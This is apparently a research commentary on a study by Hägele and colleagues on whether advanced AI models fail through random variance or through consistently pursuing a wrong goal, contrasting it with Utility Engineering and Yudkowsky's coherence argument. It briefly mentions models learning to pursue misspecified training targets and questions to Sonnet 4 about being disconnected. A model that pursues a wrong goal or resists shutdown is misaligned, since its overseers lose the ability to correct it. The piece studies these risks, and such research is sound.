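Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will more often do so in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The evidence supports this only for tasks like theirs, which had clear right answers that the models' training probably rewarded. If training rewards the wrong thing, a model can learn to pursue it consistently, which produces bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such bias to dominate as models improve if the training targets are badly specified.

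Their open-ended safety questions have no agreed target, so bias is not well defined for them. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. The team measured how much such answers varied by converting them into lists of numbers, but two answers can differ in wording and still express the same preference.

All the models in this study date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. To complete longer tasks, models must make fewer random errors or correct more of them, even if randomness accounts for most of their remaining failures. If a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it, a model that makes such an error on 1% of steps completes the task only 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, its error rate must fall to about 0.1%.

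### Why the measures disagree

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they were sometimes less coherent. Both results can be right because the two methods treat random variation differently. Fitting a utility function averages over repeated answers and treats their variation as noise around a stable value, whereas Hägele and colleagues' measure counts that variation as incoherence.

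No utility function over cities fits the taxi passenger's cyclic preferences. But the passenger makes the same mistake every time, so their incoherence is zero by Hägele's measure. A doctor who wants only to cure patients has coherent preferences, but if their diagnoses of a rare disease vary from day to day, nearly all of their errors could come from variance.

The tasks also differ in length. A model that answers with a single letter has few chances to make a mistake, but in a long programming task an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A model might therefore rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still fail to act on that ranking over hundreds of steps. The models' utilities only modestly match their free answers, which suggests that models can fail to follow their rankings even in short tasks.

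Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether people can predict an agent's errors. Nobody can say beforehand which way a random error will go, but people can predict that averaging several attempts will help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance causes 60% of a model's error, averaging ten attempts removes 54% of the error. Anyone who can run the model ten times therefore knows a reliable way to improve on its single answers, so those answers are not efficient relative to that person. Averaging works for questions but often not for actions, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment cannot go back and try again.
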